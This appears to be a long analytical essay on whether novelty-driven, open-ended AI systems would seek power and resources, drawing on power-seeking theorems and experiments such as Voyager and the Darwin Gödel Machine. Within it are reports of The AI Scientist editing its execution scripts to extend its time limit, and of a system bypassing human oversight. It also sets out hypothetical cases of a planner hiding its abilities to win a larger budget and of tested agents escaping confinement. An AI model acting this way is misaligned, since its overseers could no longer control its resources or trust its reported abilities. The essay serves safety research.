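But the objection raises the question of what goal a system would acquire from training on a novelty score. Turner has since made a related criticism of his own extension. He stands by the mathematics but thinks it has little practical relevance to AI alignment, because rewards in training mainly adjust a network and needn't become its goal. The calculation applies to a planner that maximises its novelty score, and training may not produce one.

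### Agents that are not optimal

Another objection to the original theorem is that real systems aren't optimal and don't see the whole world. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that neither optimality nor full observability is necessary. A tendency to seek power can arise in any retargetable decision-maker, which roughly means one that would be redirected to different outcomes if its goal or other settings changed. The paper's examples range from optimal to random choice and include decisions based on learning.

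Suppose an off switch leads to one outcome and a door leads to four. An optimal agent goes through the door under 4/5 of the permutations of its goal. A careless agent that follows its goal only half the time, and otherwise picks one of the five outcomes at random, also has a 4/5 chance of going through the door, averaged over the permutations. But an agent that chose between the switch and the door by tossing a coin would have only a 1/2 chance, because the number of outcomes behind each wouldn't affect its choice.

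Beal and Smith found a similar effect in a chess program that assigned random scores to positions, so the scores contained no information about who was winning. When the program played against itself at different search depths, the versions that searched further ahead consistently won. A move that leaves more positions available is more likely to lead to an extreme random score, so deeper search favoured moves that kept more options open, which is also good chess.

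These results answer the complaint about optimality but not Thorstad's objection about permutations, because retargetability still concerns what happens under most settings. In a novelty system, the distance measure is one of those settings. If a designer measured distance by the number of arches instead of by span, the bridge planner would look for different drawings. Perhaps most measures a designer might pick would make a second rack of computers worth having. If so, a designer who picked at random would probably get a planner that accepted the rack. But designers seldom pick that way, so it is more useful to ask what their chosen measure rewards.

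### When the pursuit of power is predictable

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models agents that maximise the expected value of a final outcome, without using states and rewards. He assumes nothing about their preferences except that they aren't indifferent between all outcomes. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes.

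Tarsney proves that the agent is more likely than not to choose an option that offers everything the alternative offers and more. If the option expands the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. He suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power expand the agent's abilities in roughly this way, although he admits this is an idealisation.

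Novelty can make the acceptable risk large. Suppose the planner with two lamps can try to connect two more, at some risk of freezing the screen. In 10 steps, it sees four new pictures with two lamps, 10 with four lamps, and only one with a frozen screen. Trying to connect the lamps is worthwhile at any risk below 2/3.

Most real choices involve giving something up. Tarsney's main result about such choices is that no ranking by power can both compare every pair of situations and predict which of the two an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are 10 possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. A boost lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 25% and leaves each of the others at about 8%. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the veto, while an agent that likes only one prefers the boost. Nobody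 can say which of the two gives the agent more useful power without knowing something about its goal.

A novelty seeker switches from preferring the veto to preferring the boost as its archive fills. Suppose there are 10 possible drawings, and m of them are already in the archive. The agent's chance of getting a new drawing is (10 − m)/9 with the veto and (12 − m)/12 with the boost.

| Drawings in the archive | Chance of a new drawing with the veto | Chance of a new drawing with the boost |
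|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 92% |
| 4 | 67% | 67% |
| 9 | 11% | 25% |

As long as most possible drawings would be new, the agent only needs to avoid repeats. Once only a few new ones are left, it needs to be able to produce those in particular. So predicting which kind of power a novelty-seeking agent will choose requires knowing what it has already produced.

Tarsney thinks the pursuit of power is easier to predict when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most of his agents would find such power tempting, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to pursue it. He thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little in a world like today's, where even the most powerful individuals face rivals and pursuing power usually carries serious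 risks.

More power for one agent needn't mean less for another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would go along with any suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

A planner scored on the number of new observations could use near-absolute power to arrange something new to see at every step. But if a planner can earn points for at most 10 strings and is certain it can type 10, it is already assured of the maximum score, so near-absolute power wouldn't help. Without the limit of 10, the throughput argument would apply.

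## The argument that open-ended generators have no goals about the world

A planner that types strings picks each one by looking ahead to its future score. Many open-ended systems don't look ahead at all, and there is a simple argument that such systems have no reason to seek resources or power:

1. The standard argument for power-seeking is about systems that have a world-state goal and choose their acts by predicting how well those acts will serve it.
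2. A generator scores finished outputs by comparing them with an archive, so its score doesn't depend on how the rest of the world is arranged.
3. No step in a generator predicts how more computers, money or access would raise its later scores.
4. A generator therefore has no reason to acquire any of these things.

The first premise fits the usual statement of instrumental convergence. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes it roughly as the claim that many agents will find power conducive to their goals and "hence will pursue power". That "hence" depends on the agent working out that power would help and acting on it, which a generator does not do.

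*Selection vs Control* makes the same distinction more generally. Selection picks among options that already exist, as a filter does, while control acts as events unfold, like a heat-seeking missile that steers by its sensors. Novelty search is mostly selection. But in simple selection an option's quality doesn't depend on earlier choices, whereas each drawing that enters the bridge program's archive lowers the score of similar drawings later. A planner could exploit this by choosing the order of its drawings, but novelty search only compares each candidate with the current archive.

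The argument relies on two protections, that the score is about outputs and that the generator doesn't plan. The first is weak by itself, because the planner that types strings still needs to keep running and could use more computing power. A process that doesn't plan can also have a score about the world. If an experimenter breeds robots for the amount of scrap metal they bring back, no step in the breeding involves planning, but the robots will get better at collecting scrap metal. So the argument depends mainly on the absence of planning, and even that may not be enough.

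### The case for search without objectives

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, provide some of the best support for this argument, although they don't discuss power. They claim that searching directly for an ambitious target usually fails because the steps that lead to it don't resemble it. Humans, for example, descend from something like a flatworm, and anyone selecting for resemblance to humans would have passed over flatworms.

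They also point to Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users found pictures that looked like cars, faces and butterflies, but the immediate ancestors mostly looked like something else. Users who set out to breed a particular kind of picture were often frustrated. When researchers set finished Picbreeder pictures as targets, the same algorithm couldn't effectively breed them again.

If this is right, two points about power follow. First, the agents that Omohundro and Bostrom describe have a fixed goal to protect, whereas Lehman and Stanley say novelty doesn't favour any particular part of the search space. The bridge program, for example, has no final bridge to reach and then defend. Second, a search that built up resources for years to serve some distant purpose would be pursuing an ambitious objective, which is the strategy Lehman and Stanley expect to fail, so the most creative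 systems might be the ones that never try to gain power.

The second point is less convincing than the first, because an agent can plan to acquire the means of discovery without knowing what it will discover. Nobody can say what the next good bridge design will look like, but it is easy to predict that twice as many computers will test twice as many designs.

An experiment in the same paper illustrates this. Lehman and Stanley generated 360 random mazes, with shortest routes of between 10 and 100 steps, and bred small programs to steer a robot through them. They compared selecting programs for novelty, for nearness to the goal, and at random. Each method had ten runs per maze, with 500 programs in each generation and a limit of 200, 400 or 600 generations. Novelty search solved the most mazes, but no method reliably solved many of the mazes with routes longer than 80 steps. Novelty search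 also improved more than the other two methods when given more generations.

More computation therefore helped, although nobody knew in advance which intermediate programs would be useful. A planner running the search would have had a reason to want a higher limit. The search itself did nothing to raise it, because the experimenters set the limit and the selection step did not take it into account.

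### Is novelty a rival to power or a means to it?

Vendrov drew a much stronger conclusion from the same paper in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum thread, where he asked whether instrumental convergence is "just plain false". Coherent agents make choices consistent with maximising expected value under one consistent set of preferences. Vendrov suggested that if Lehman and Stanley are right, incoherent searches for novelty will reliably outcompete coherent agents that protect fixed goals.

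A commenter replied that pursuing novelty isn't incoherent. The usual test for incoherence is whether a trader could drain the agent of money. An agent that prefers bridge A to B, B to C and C to A will keep paying a small fee for each swap forever. A novelty seeker that has seen none of the three might pay to see each one, but it stops after three fees because all of them are then in its archive. Its preferences among bridges seem to change, but they are consistent as preferences over histories, which include the bridges it has already seen.

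The same commenter argued that novelty is itself a convergent means, because learning tends to increase power. For example, an agent that wants computers might have one known supplier, who will provide 10, and one untried supplier, who will provide either 16 or none with equal probability. If the agent has to choose without investigating, it takes the 10. If it can investigate first, it gets 13 on average, so investigating is worth up to three computers.

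This example shows why an agent that wants power would also seek some novelty. It doesn't show that a novelty seeker would want power, which is the question here. The agent in the example stops investigating once nothing it could learn would change its choice of supplier, while a novelty seeker has no such stopping point.

Finally, the commenter argued that a coherent planner who saw proof that incoherent searches win would harness one. Someone in the thread objected that the planner might not stay in charge. They argued that if the search is superior, competition would remove the planner, and "dissolving into" would describe the result better than "harnessing". They also noted that successful organisms, from bacteria to humans, are easy to exploit with the right series of bets.

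Neither outcome removes the incentive to gather resources. A planner that runs a novelty search still needs computers to run it on, and bacteria compete for food without having coherent preferences. Another commenter similarly thought that competent entities commonly resist attempts on their lives, try to become smarter and want resources, but that whether they become coherent is a different question. The commenter imagined a growing mind whose options keep multiplying and whose projects never settle into one direction. Such a mind would be very open-ended and might want a great many resources.

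The commenters in the thread didn't settle whether an evolutionary search with limited computing power would produce planners. The first commenter declined to claim that it would and said it seems to depend on the objective. A system trained to recognise images, for example, probably wouldn't learn long-term planning.

### What the search rewards and what its products want

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels, and the no-goals argument can be true at one and false at another. In their comparison with biological evolution, they treat evolution as if someone had set it up to produce beneficial intelligence.

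| Level | Biological evolution | The bridge program |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective: what the experimenter hopes for | Beneficial intelligence | New bridges worth building |
| Explicit incentives: what drives the search | Surviving and reproducing | Drawings unlike those in the archive |
| Agent incentives: what the search's products pursue | Food, sex and much else | Nothing if they are drawings, but possibly many things if they are software designers that learn |

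The no-goals argument holds for the explicit incentives of a novelty search but not for the ideal objective, because the people running the program do have goals about the world and may well buy more computers. It may also fail for the agents that the search produces, and the power-seeking argument is strongest for those agents.

In an ordinary search, the explicit incentive is nearly always a direct translation of the ideal objective. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the explicit incentive is more like a guess about which pressures will lead to creativity. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to someone regulating an economy, and expect this indirectness to make the results harder to control.

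The agents that an open-ended search produces can then develop incentives that differ from those of the search. Hunger helped our ancestors survive, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that such drift isn't always bad, because love, justice and creativity would have disappeared as inefficiencies if people had single-mindedly maximised reproduction. They contrast this with the paperclip maximiser, a standard thought experiment about an AI that would turn the planet into paperclips even though it could see that the goal was trivial. Agents produced by an open-ended search might instead outgrow the incentive that shaped them.

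An agent that outgrew its novelty score could lose the reasons the score gave it to acquire resources. But people who care about more than reproduction still gather resources, because science, art and charity need them. The standard argument would apply fully to an agent that replaced its novelty score with goals about the world. Ecoffet and colleagues say that an evolved agent's makers would have to find out whether it is indifferent to being turned off.

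Agents trained with rewards raise a similar problem. Turner argues on his website, TurnTrout, that a reward changes an agent without necessarily becoming its goal. An agent rewarded for novel observations might come to value whatever usually preceded them, such as opening doors. It could then keep opening doors even when there was nothing new behind them.

The evidence on whether people can correct such products afterwards is mixed. Ecoffet and colleagues note that breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve.

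### Acquisition without planning

Selection can also produce acquisitive behaviour in systems that never plan. Tierra, which Thomas Ray described in 1991, was a digital world where self-copying programs, descended from one written by a person, shared a computer's memory. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, evolution then produced an arms race between parasites, which exploit other programs to reproduce, and hyperparasites, which exploit the parasites. Programs that used what belonged to others left more copies, so this behaviour could spread without any program foreseeing its benefit.

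Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, states the general principle in its behavioural selection model that a cognitive pattern spreads to the extent that it leads to behaviour that causes the pattern to be selected. The model also allows for some patterns being more likely to arise in the first place. The principle does not require the pattern to include a plan.

The bridge program could be open to the same process if it bred software designers on a shared computer. Suppose one designer in 1,000 has a mutation that makes it hold on to idle processors. The extra computing lets it draw stranger bridges, so it leaves 20% more descendants per generation than the others. The mutants would make up half the population after 38 generations and 99% after 64. If every designer had the same computing time and no way round the limit, the mutation would bring no advantage, so selection would not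 spread it.

Tierra is imperfect evidence about novelty objectives, though, because it rewarded survival and copying directly. A parasite could succeed by filling the memory with identical copies of itself. In a novelty search, similar designers would lower one another's scores, so the 20% advantage would probably shrink as the mutants spread. Taking processors would remain an advantage only if it kept leading to different bridges.

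However, a novelty score can encourage a first attempt to seize memory where Tierra's rules wouldn't. If the score compares how designers behave as well as what they draw, the first designer to seize a neighbour's memory gets a high score because no earlier designer did so. It could enter the archive even if the seizure brought it no benefit.

Experiments provide a little evidence that novelty search doesn't in itself favour acquiring resources. Evolving programs often suffer from bloat, growing larger without working better, which is a modest form of unplanned acquisition. Lehman and Stanley report that novelty search is less prone to bloat than selecting programs for an objective. Those programs had no other programs to exploit, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen on a shared computer.

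This also weakens another reassuring argument, which *The Selfish Machine* describes. In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that machines needn't develop human-like drives for dominance, because natural selection didn't produce machines. Their argument is less reassuring about agents that a selection process did produce, and how much less depends on whether acquisitive agents did better in that process.

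### When testing an output is an act

Under the second premise of the no-goals argument, an output is a finished object that the generator only compares with others. This is true of a drawing, but if the output is a program or a robot controller, the generator has to run it to find out what it does, and running it can change the world before the generator has calculated a score.

Ecoffet and colleagues use the term "selective discovery" for finding desirable outputs without ever testing a catastrophic one. They propose a simple benchmark in which novelty search must find as many ways of moving as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall. Giving the crash a low score wouldn't be enough, because the damage would already have happened.

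The same applies to acquisition. If the bridge program tests a software designer on a computer with an internet connection, and the designer copies itself to another machine, rejecting it afterwards removes it from the breeding population but not from the other machine. This could happen even if neither the generator nor the designer has a goal. Lehman and Stanley mention that researchers have used novelty search to find hidden bugs in models of software, so a search for unusual behaviour could plausibly find a gap in its own confinement sometimes.

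Ecoffet and colleagues suggest another experiment that could be adapted to study this. An experimenter runs a search for a fixed time, copies it several times, and continues each copy with different random numbers to see how far the copies diverge. Giving half the copies access to spare simulated computers would show whether variants that acquire resources spread when resources are available.

### A planner inside the loop

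Newer generators often use a language model to propose changes to old outputs or to judge new ones. Whether this introduces planning depends on how the engineers connect the model. A model that receives one old bridge drawing and an instruction to alter it may plan within its answer, for example by placing the piers before the deck, but it doesn't plan for the bridge program's score next month.

If the engineers also gave the model the history of scores, the computing bill and an email account, it could infer that a larger computing budget would produce more new bridges, and email a request for one. The third premise would then be false, even though the formula for novelty had not changed.

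*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that engineers will face pressure to make such changes. The methods that let a system choose actions can also help it choose which data to learn from, how long to compute, when to use outside software or the internet, and how to get new data. Systems that do these things should learn better and have an economic advantage. If so, a pure generator may be safe but uncompetitive, and its owners may turn it into a planner.

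Hughes and colleagues likewise think that the danger grows when open-ended systems act directly in an environment. They describe open-ended search as an aggressive form of exploration and suggest borrowing reinforcement learning methods that limit risky exploration and side effects.

### Four designs compared

Whether acquisition pays depends on how far ahead the score reaches, whether the budget can change and what the system can touch.

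| Design | Horizon | Budget | Access to the world | Does acquisition pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot generator | None, since nothing follows the output | Fixed for each request | Returns an output and does nothing else | No |
| Selection loop with a fixed budget | One test per candidate | Same cap for every candidate | None if tests run in isolation | No, unless a candidate can get past the cap |
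| Agent trained over long episodes | Length of an episode | Can depend on the agent's acts | Whatever its environment allows | Yes, if extra means repay their cost before the episode ends |
| Language-model planner told to find new things | Often no stated end | Set by the operator, but the planner may be able to ask for more | Any tools and accounts the operator connects | Yes, unless the task has a limit it can already reach |

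The one-shot generator is the clearest case for the no-goals argument. Even if it could obtain more computers, it would have no later output to use them on. Someone else could still use its output to cause harm, but that wouldn't be power-seeking by the generator.

The selection loop is nearly as safe if something outside the candidates' reach enforces the cap. Its safety depends more than that of the other three designs on details unrelated to the novelty score, such as whether a candidate under test can open a network connection.

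An agent trained over long episodes can learn to acquire resources without predicting that they will help. In the earlier investment example, accepting more computers increased total reward over horizons longer than 10 days. An untrained agent might accept such offers at random. In 30-day episodes it would get more reward when it accepted, so training would make accepting more likely. The same training would teach it to decline if episodes lasted eight days. Trial and error can therefore produce the resource acquisition that the third premise assumes only prediction can produce. An agent that has learned to accept may keep doing so in later settings where accepting doesn't increase its reward.

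The language-model planner needs no such training, because it can infer the value of more computing from general knowledge. A vague instruction increases the risk that it will seek more. "Find new bridge designs" has no end, whereas "find 100 new bridge designs by Friday with this account" leaves little use for more computers if the account covers the work. The model may also have learned from its other training to stay within its permissions.

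### The risks that Sheth and colleagues list

Sheth and colleagues, who mainly have agents of this last kind in mind, set out seven risks of open-ended AI:

| Risk | What it means |
|---|---|
| Unpredictability | Later outputs are harder to foresee, including any harmful ones |
| Creativity against control | Guidance that worked early on may fail as the system and its environment change |
| Misalignment | Values emerge from the process instead of a stated objective, and they can drift |
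| Poor traceability | Small differences cascade, so results are hard to reproduce or explain |
| Wasted resources | Long, expensive runs may produce little of value |
| Social harm | People may lose influence over discovery, or misleading outputs may change their values |
| Trade-offs | No design can maximise speed, novelty and safety together |

Sheth and colleagues don't list resource acquisition among the risks. The fifth risk is that people will spend too much on a system, which is different from the system acquiring resources for itself. Their example is FunSearch, which searches for useful programs and needed about a million iterations to find a new method for packing items into bins. The third risk comes closest because it allows for unintended drives, which could include a drive to acquire resources. But they don't argue that novelty makes that drive more likely than any other.

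Their case for unpredictability starts from the novelty condition in the definition of open-endedness, which applies to the content of the outputs. An engineer may be unable to guess what the bridge program's 10,000th drawing will look like but still be certain that it will be a drawing. Unpredictable outputs lead to unpredictable behaviour only when the outputs are themselves actions or agents.

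Drift is more relevant to acquisition. Sheth and colleagues define the estimated risk of an output as the harm that an observer expects from it, given what the observer has seen so far. An output is acceptable if this risk is at most a threshold ε, and certification fails when an acceptable output is followed by an unacceptable one. Approving the system based on its early outputs therefore isn't enough.

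The mutant designers show how much the timing of a check can matter. At the start, when one designer in 1,000 holds on to processors, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including a mutant. After 20 generations, mutants make up 3.7% of the population, and the chance rises to about 98%. This supports Sheth and colleagues' recommendation to keep evaluating open-ended systems as they run. They also suggest having lightweight monitors screen every output and pass doubtful ones to more capable reviewers.

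Several other proposals by Sheth and colleagues would directly affect whether the system benefits from acquiring resources. Isolating the system removes its access to outside resources. Limiting how much novelty or complexity it may add at each step would make more computing power less useful to it, though they propose this limit so that people can keep up with the outputs.

Another proposal is to let the system explore only within a distance ε of behaviour that people already know to be safe. This works only if new outputs don't automatically count as safe. If the bridge program may draw any span within 2 metres of an approved one, and the span of each accepted drawing then counts as approved, it can get from 10 metres to 100 in 45 steps without breaking the rule.

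Sheth and colleagues also recommend adaptive resource budgets, because nobody knows in advance how long a useful discovery will take. For a planner, an adaptive budget can create the incentive that a fixed budget removes. Suppose the owners double the bridge planner's computing time whenever it produces more new drawings than in the previous month. If it releases 30 finished drawings at once, it will struggle to beat that total the next month. If it releases 9, 10 and 11 over three months instead, its computing time doubles twice. A planner that knows the rule therefore has a reason to hide its abilities from the people who set its budget.

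## What novelty-driven systems have done in experiments

Most of the evidence so far has come from theorems and invented cases. An experiment could test the question more directly by training some agents for novelty and others of equal ability for an ordinary task. It would put them all in a world where they could avoid shutdown, gather resources and interfere with one another, and count how often each group did each of these things.

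The novelty-trained and task-trained agents need equal ability because a more capable agent will usually survive longer and gather more, whatever its goal. The task-trained group is necessary because its agents also have reasons to gather resources. If 60 of 100 agents in each group took spare computers, novelty training would have made no difference. The resources also shouldn't count as new outputs, or the experimenter couldn't tell whether an agent took them to help it produce something new or because taking them already counted as new.

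The best-known experiments with novelty-driven systems were designed for other purposes, and each provides evidence about only part of the comparison. The oldest evidence is about survival.

### Curiosity in video games

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two robot simulations and two mazes. In most of them, curiosity was the agent's only reward. A neural network reduced each screen to a list of features, the agent predicted the features of the next screen, and its reward was the size of its prediction error.

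The agents never saw the game's score during this training, but the best-performing version collected more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers tend to show players new things as they progress, so seeking novelty often means playing well. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

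The agents also learned to avoid dying, although they were not rewarded for survival. Agents normally receive a signal when a game ends, and no reward counts after that point, so an agent that earns something at every step has a reason to stay alive, whatever the reward is for. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, one point for each step alive is enough to teach an agent to score well. Burda and colleagues therefore removed the signal, so that death was just a jump back to the start of the game. The agents still avoided dying, because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well. When a Breakout agent runs out of lives, for example, the half-broken wall turns back into the familiar full one.

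An agent trained on a novelty reward can learn to preserve itself without a survival bonus, at least when dying returns it to familiar parts of the environment. Suppose an agent earns 2 points of surprise per step in its current part of a game, and dying sends it back through the familiar opening, where it earns 0.5 points per step for 100 steps. It loses 150 points by dying. If each death instead started a newly generated level worth 3 points per step, the agent would gain 100 points over the same 100 steps by dying, and it would learn to die under the same reward. Kiefer objects that a variety seeker's attitude to death depends on how the designer models death, and this objection applies to these games too.

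Task-trained agents would also learn to stay alive in many of these games, because dead players score no points. Burda and colleagues didn't compare how well the two kinds of agent survived, so their result doesn't show that novelty makes self-preservation stronger.

Death in a game also differs from permanent shutdown, because a program can die thousands of times in training and learn from each death, but it can't learn from a shutdown that ends its training. To avoid such a shutdown, the program would have to predict it or carry over a habit learned from milder setbacks.

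The experiments provide less evidence about resources and control. In Super Mario Bros., the agent explored much more when it trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game instead of 128, discovering 11 levels, finding secret rooms and defeating bosses. This fits the throughput argument's premise that more computing brings more novelty. But the experimenters provided the extra copies, and the agent had no way to ask for them.

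When curiosity drove both sides in two-player Pong, the rallies grew so long that the game's emulator broke down, flashing random colours and ignoring the controls. Neither side learned to crush the other, as players who wanted to win might have tried to. However, one network controlled both paddles and earned nothing for winning, so the sides had no conflict of interest. The result shows only that curiosity about a shared game can favour keeping it going.

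Burda and colleagues also tested the noisy-television problem in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward for reaching a goal in the room furthest from the start. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, but agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. When Burda and colleagues added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

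The agent could use the television to produce novelty without going anywhere. As the earlier calculations suggested, such a source can reduce an agent's interest in the rest of its world. But these agents had a mixed reward, and the experiment measured how soon they reached a goal, not whether they gathered or protected anything.

### Gathering materials in Minecraft

Minecraft is a better place to look for resource acquisition, because players must collect materials to make almost anything. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays the game through short programs written by GPT-4, a language model. The prompt gave GPT-4 the overall goal of "discovering as many diverse things as possible", and GPT-4 proposed one task after another. The prompt also included the agent's position, health and belongings, and lists of completed and failed tasks, which served as a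 rough archive. The system also stored successful programs in a library for reuse.

Wang and colleagues compare this to novelty search, but the agent was a planner that followed an instruction and relied on what GPT-4 already knew about Minecraft. Nobody trained it on novelty or scored it with a formula.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. In all three runs it made wooden, stone and iron tools, after an average of 6, 11 and 21 rounds respectively. It made a diamond tool in only one run, after 102 rounds. AutoGPT, another agent built on GPT-4, needed 92, 94 and 135 rounds for the same three types of tool and never made a diamond one.

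An agent told to discover diverse things gathered many materials and made better and better tools. But Wang and colleagues measured discovery by counting different items, so the first piece of iron counted as a discovery whether or not it was useful later.

Repeated gathering is better evidence that the agent treated materials as means. In one example, a game message showed that the agent needed seven more iron ingots to make an iron chestplate. A chestplate takes eight, so the agent already had one, and the other seven would add nothing to its count of different items. They were worth collecting only because they would let the agent make a chestplate, which would be a new item. The instructions to GPT-4 encouraged this kind of reasoning by saying that the next task shouldn't be too hard because the agent might not yet have the necessary resources.

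Wang and colleagues also tested the agent on assigned tasks, including making a diamond pickaxe. They cleared its belongings, put it in a new world and had GPT-4 divide each task into steps. These results can be set beside the ones for open-ended discovery:

| Instruction | Program library | Runs that made a diamond tool | Average rounds in successful runs | Limit on rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
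| Discover diverse things | yes | 1 of 3 | 102 | 160 |
| Discover diverse things | no | 0 of 3 | – | 160 |
| Make a diamond pickaxe | yes | 3 of 3 | 19 | 50 |
| Make a diamond pickaxe | no | 2 of 3 | 36 | 50 |

The first and third rows aren't a fair comparison, because the agent with the assigned task already had a library built while exploring. In the fairer comparison, between the rows without a library, the assigned task also led to diamond more often and in far fewer rounds. This is weak evidence, because each row had only three runs and the method of choosing steps differed. But it suggests that a task that requires a scarce resource can drive an agent towards it more strongly than a general novelty objective, which counts a diamond the same as a cactus except for the new items it can be used to make.

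Wang and colleagues tested which parts of Voyager mattered by removing or replacing them. Choosing tasks at random reduced the number of items found by 93%, and removing the step that checked whether a task had succeeded reduced it by 73%. Without the library, progress tended to level off. Choosing tasks at random also removed the instruction to discover diverse things, but Wang and colleagues attribute the 93% drop to the order of the tasks, which may be too hard when tried out of sequence. The tests therefore help explain why the agent was good at discovery, but they don't show what goals the instruction gave it.

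A more useful test would give the same agent several instructions, such as to discover new items, build a house or keep a farm, and record how much it gathered beyond what its current project required. The test would be better still if some of the materials belonged to another player, because taking iron from an unclaimed hillside is a normal part of the game and so only a mild form of resource acquisition.

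### Programs that rewrite themselves

Voyager added programs to its library but couldn't change the method it used to improve. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) makes this point about several open-ended systems from that period and describes later ones that rewrite more of themselves.

One of these is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, presented as an open-ended search for better coding agents. It starts with a single agent, consisting of a fixed language model and some code that tells the model how to work. The system then repeats four steps:

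1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. The parent's record on a coding benchmark goes to a language model, which suggests an improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent takes the benchmark, and it enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a subset of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

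The system has an archive but no novelty score. It tends to pick parents with high benchmark scores and few working offspring. In a simplified version of this rule, an agent's weight is its score divided by one more than its number of offspring. An agent that solves 50% of the problems and has four offspring gets a weight of 10, while one that solves 20% and has none gets 20, so the system would pick the weaker agent twice as often. The rule favours agents with few offspring even if they are exact copies of one another, whereas novelty search would give copies a low score.

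Zhang and colleagues ran two reduced versions of the system to see which parts mattered. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so later agents' better coding skills were never used to make further improvements. The other had no archive and always modified the latest working agent. The full system outperformed these versions on both benchmarks. An archive lets the search return to an older agent after a bad change, or continue from a weak agent whose descendants go on to score well. Twice on the path to the best SWE-bench agent, a new agent scored below its parent but later led to one that beat all its predecessors.

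These comparisons show that keeping many starting points improved performance on a task. They don't isolate the effect of novelty, because the benchmark guided all three versions. In the full system, the benchmark influences both the choice of parents and the suggestions for improvement. To test what novelty alone would produce, an experimenter would have to remove the benchmark from both, reward agents for differing from those in the archive, and see which abilities still developed.

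Some of the improvements look like a small step towards using more resources. The agents came to make several attempts at each problem and use another language model to choose the best one, which takes more computing than a single attempt. Omohundro's argument would predict this for a system that gains from getting more answers right, and here the gain came from a task score. The agents also gained power in the sense that they became more capable in general, without taking anything from anyone. The best one from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of the Polyglot problems, about twice as many as the original agent, although it had never trained on them.

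Zhang and colleagues report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. This is mildly reassuring, but the agents had few chances to misbehave. They ran in isolated environments with strict time limits and limited network access, and they couldn't change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. People supplied the experiment's resources. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a significant amount in language model fees.

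Later systems have changed how the search judges agents and how much of themselves agents can edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Suppose one agent scores 40 and its descendants reach 42, while another scores 30 and its descendants reach 60. This kind of measure can favour the second agent.

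This is still a task score, but it is based on how an agent's descendants perform, which matters for the selection argument in the previous section. A habit of building up tools or storage might lower an agent's own score but raise its descendants' scores. Selecting agents by their descendants' scores could then spread the habit even if no agent planned for it. The survey doesn't report that this has happened.

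The same survey describes Gödel Agent, which alters its own program while running and aims to search every possible agent design. It also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which develops its own tools while working on software problems. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Gödel Agent and a newer system, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and have improved across several kinds of task.

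The wider access makes it more important to know exactly what such a system can edit. An agent that can rewrite its method of improvement but not its score still has to do better at the task. If it can also edit the score or the archive, it could use the shortcuts described earlier, such as deleting old entries. Engineers determine what the agent can edit, and neither case requires a novelty objective.

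### Getting round a time limit

*The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced a system of the same name that uses language models to propose research ideas, run experiments and write papers. The system is one of the clearest cases of an open-ended system trying to get more resources than its developers gave it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system, which ran under fixed time limits, modified its own execution scripts in an attempt to extend its run time.

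Running time beyond the limit is a resource, so changing the script to get it counts as attempted resource acquisition. But novelty's role is unclear, because a time limit stops a long experiment whether its idea is new or old. A system that only repeated published experiments would have had the same reason to change the script.

An experimenter could test this by giving the system some new ideas and some published results to reproduce, under the same time limit, and measuring how often it edits the script when it reaches the limit, as well as the total number of edits. Suppose 40 of 100 experiments on new ideas reach the limit and the system edits the script in 10 of them, while 8 of 100 reproductions reach the limit and it edits the script in 2. New ideas would then lead to five times as many edits, but the system would edit the script in a quarter of the runs that reached the limit in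 both groups. Novelty would matter only because new experiments take longer. The higher total might still be a concern, but longer time limits would probably reduce it more than a different objective would.

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 such accounts, covering the work of more than 100 researchers. In one, a system bypassed human oversight of a physical task. In another, a game-playing agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations in the game to feign success. They chose the accounts for being surprising, so the collection can't show how common such behaviour is or which objectives make it more likely. But it shows that systems trained on ordinary rewards also get round limits. Dharna and colleagues attribute the behaviour mainly to objectives and constraints that don't fully express what the designers wanted.

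If agents broke out of a test mainly to find out how their scorer worked, that wouldn't by itself indicate a novelty objective, though it might look like curiosity. Any agent with a score can benefit from knowing how the scoring works.

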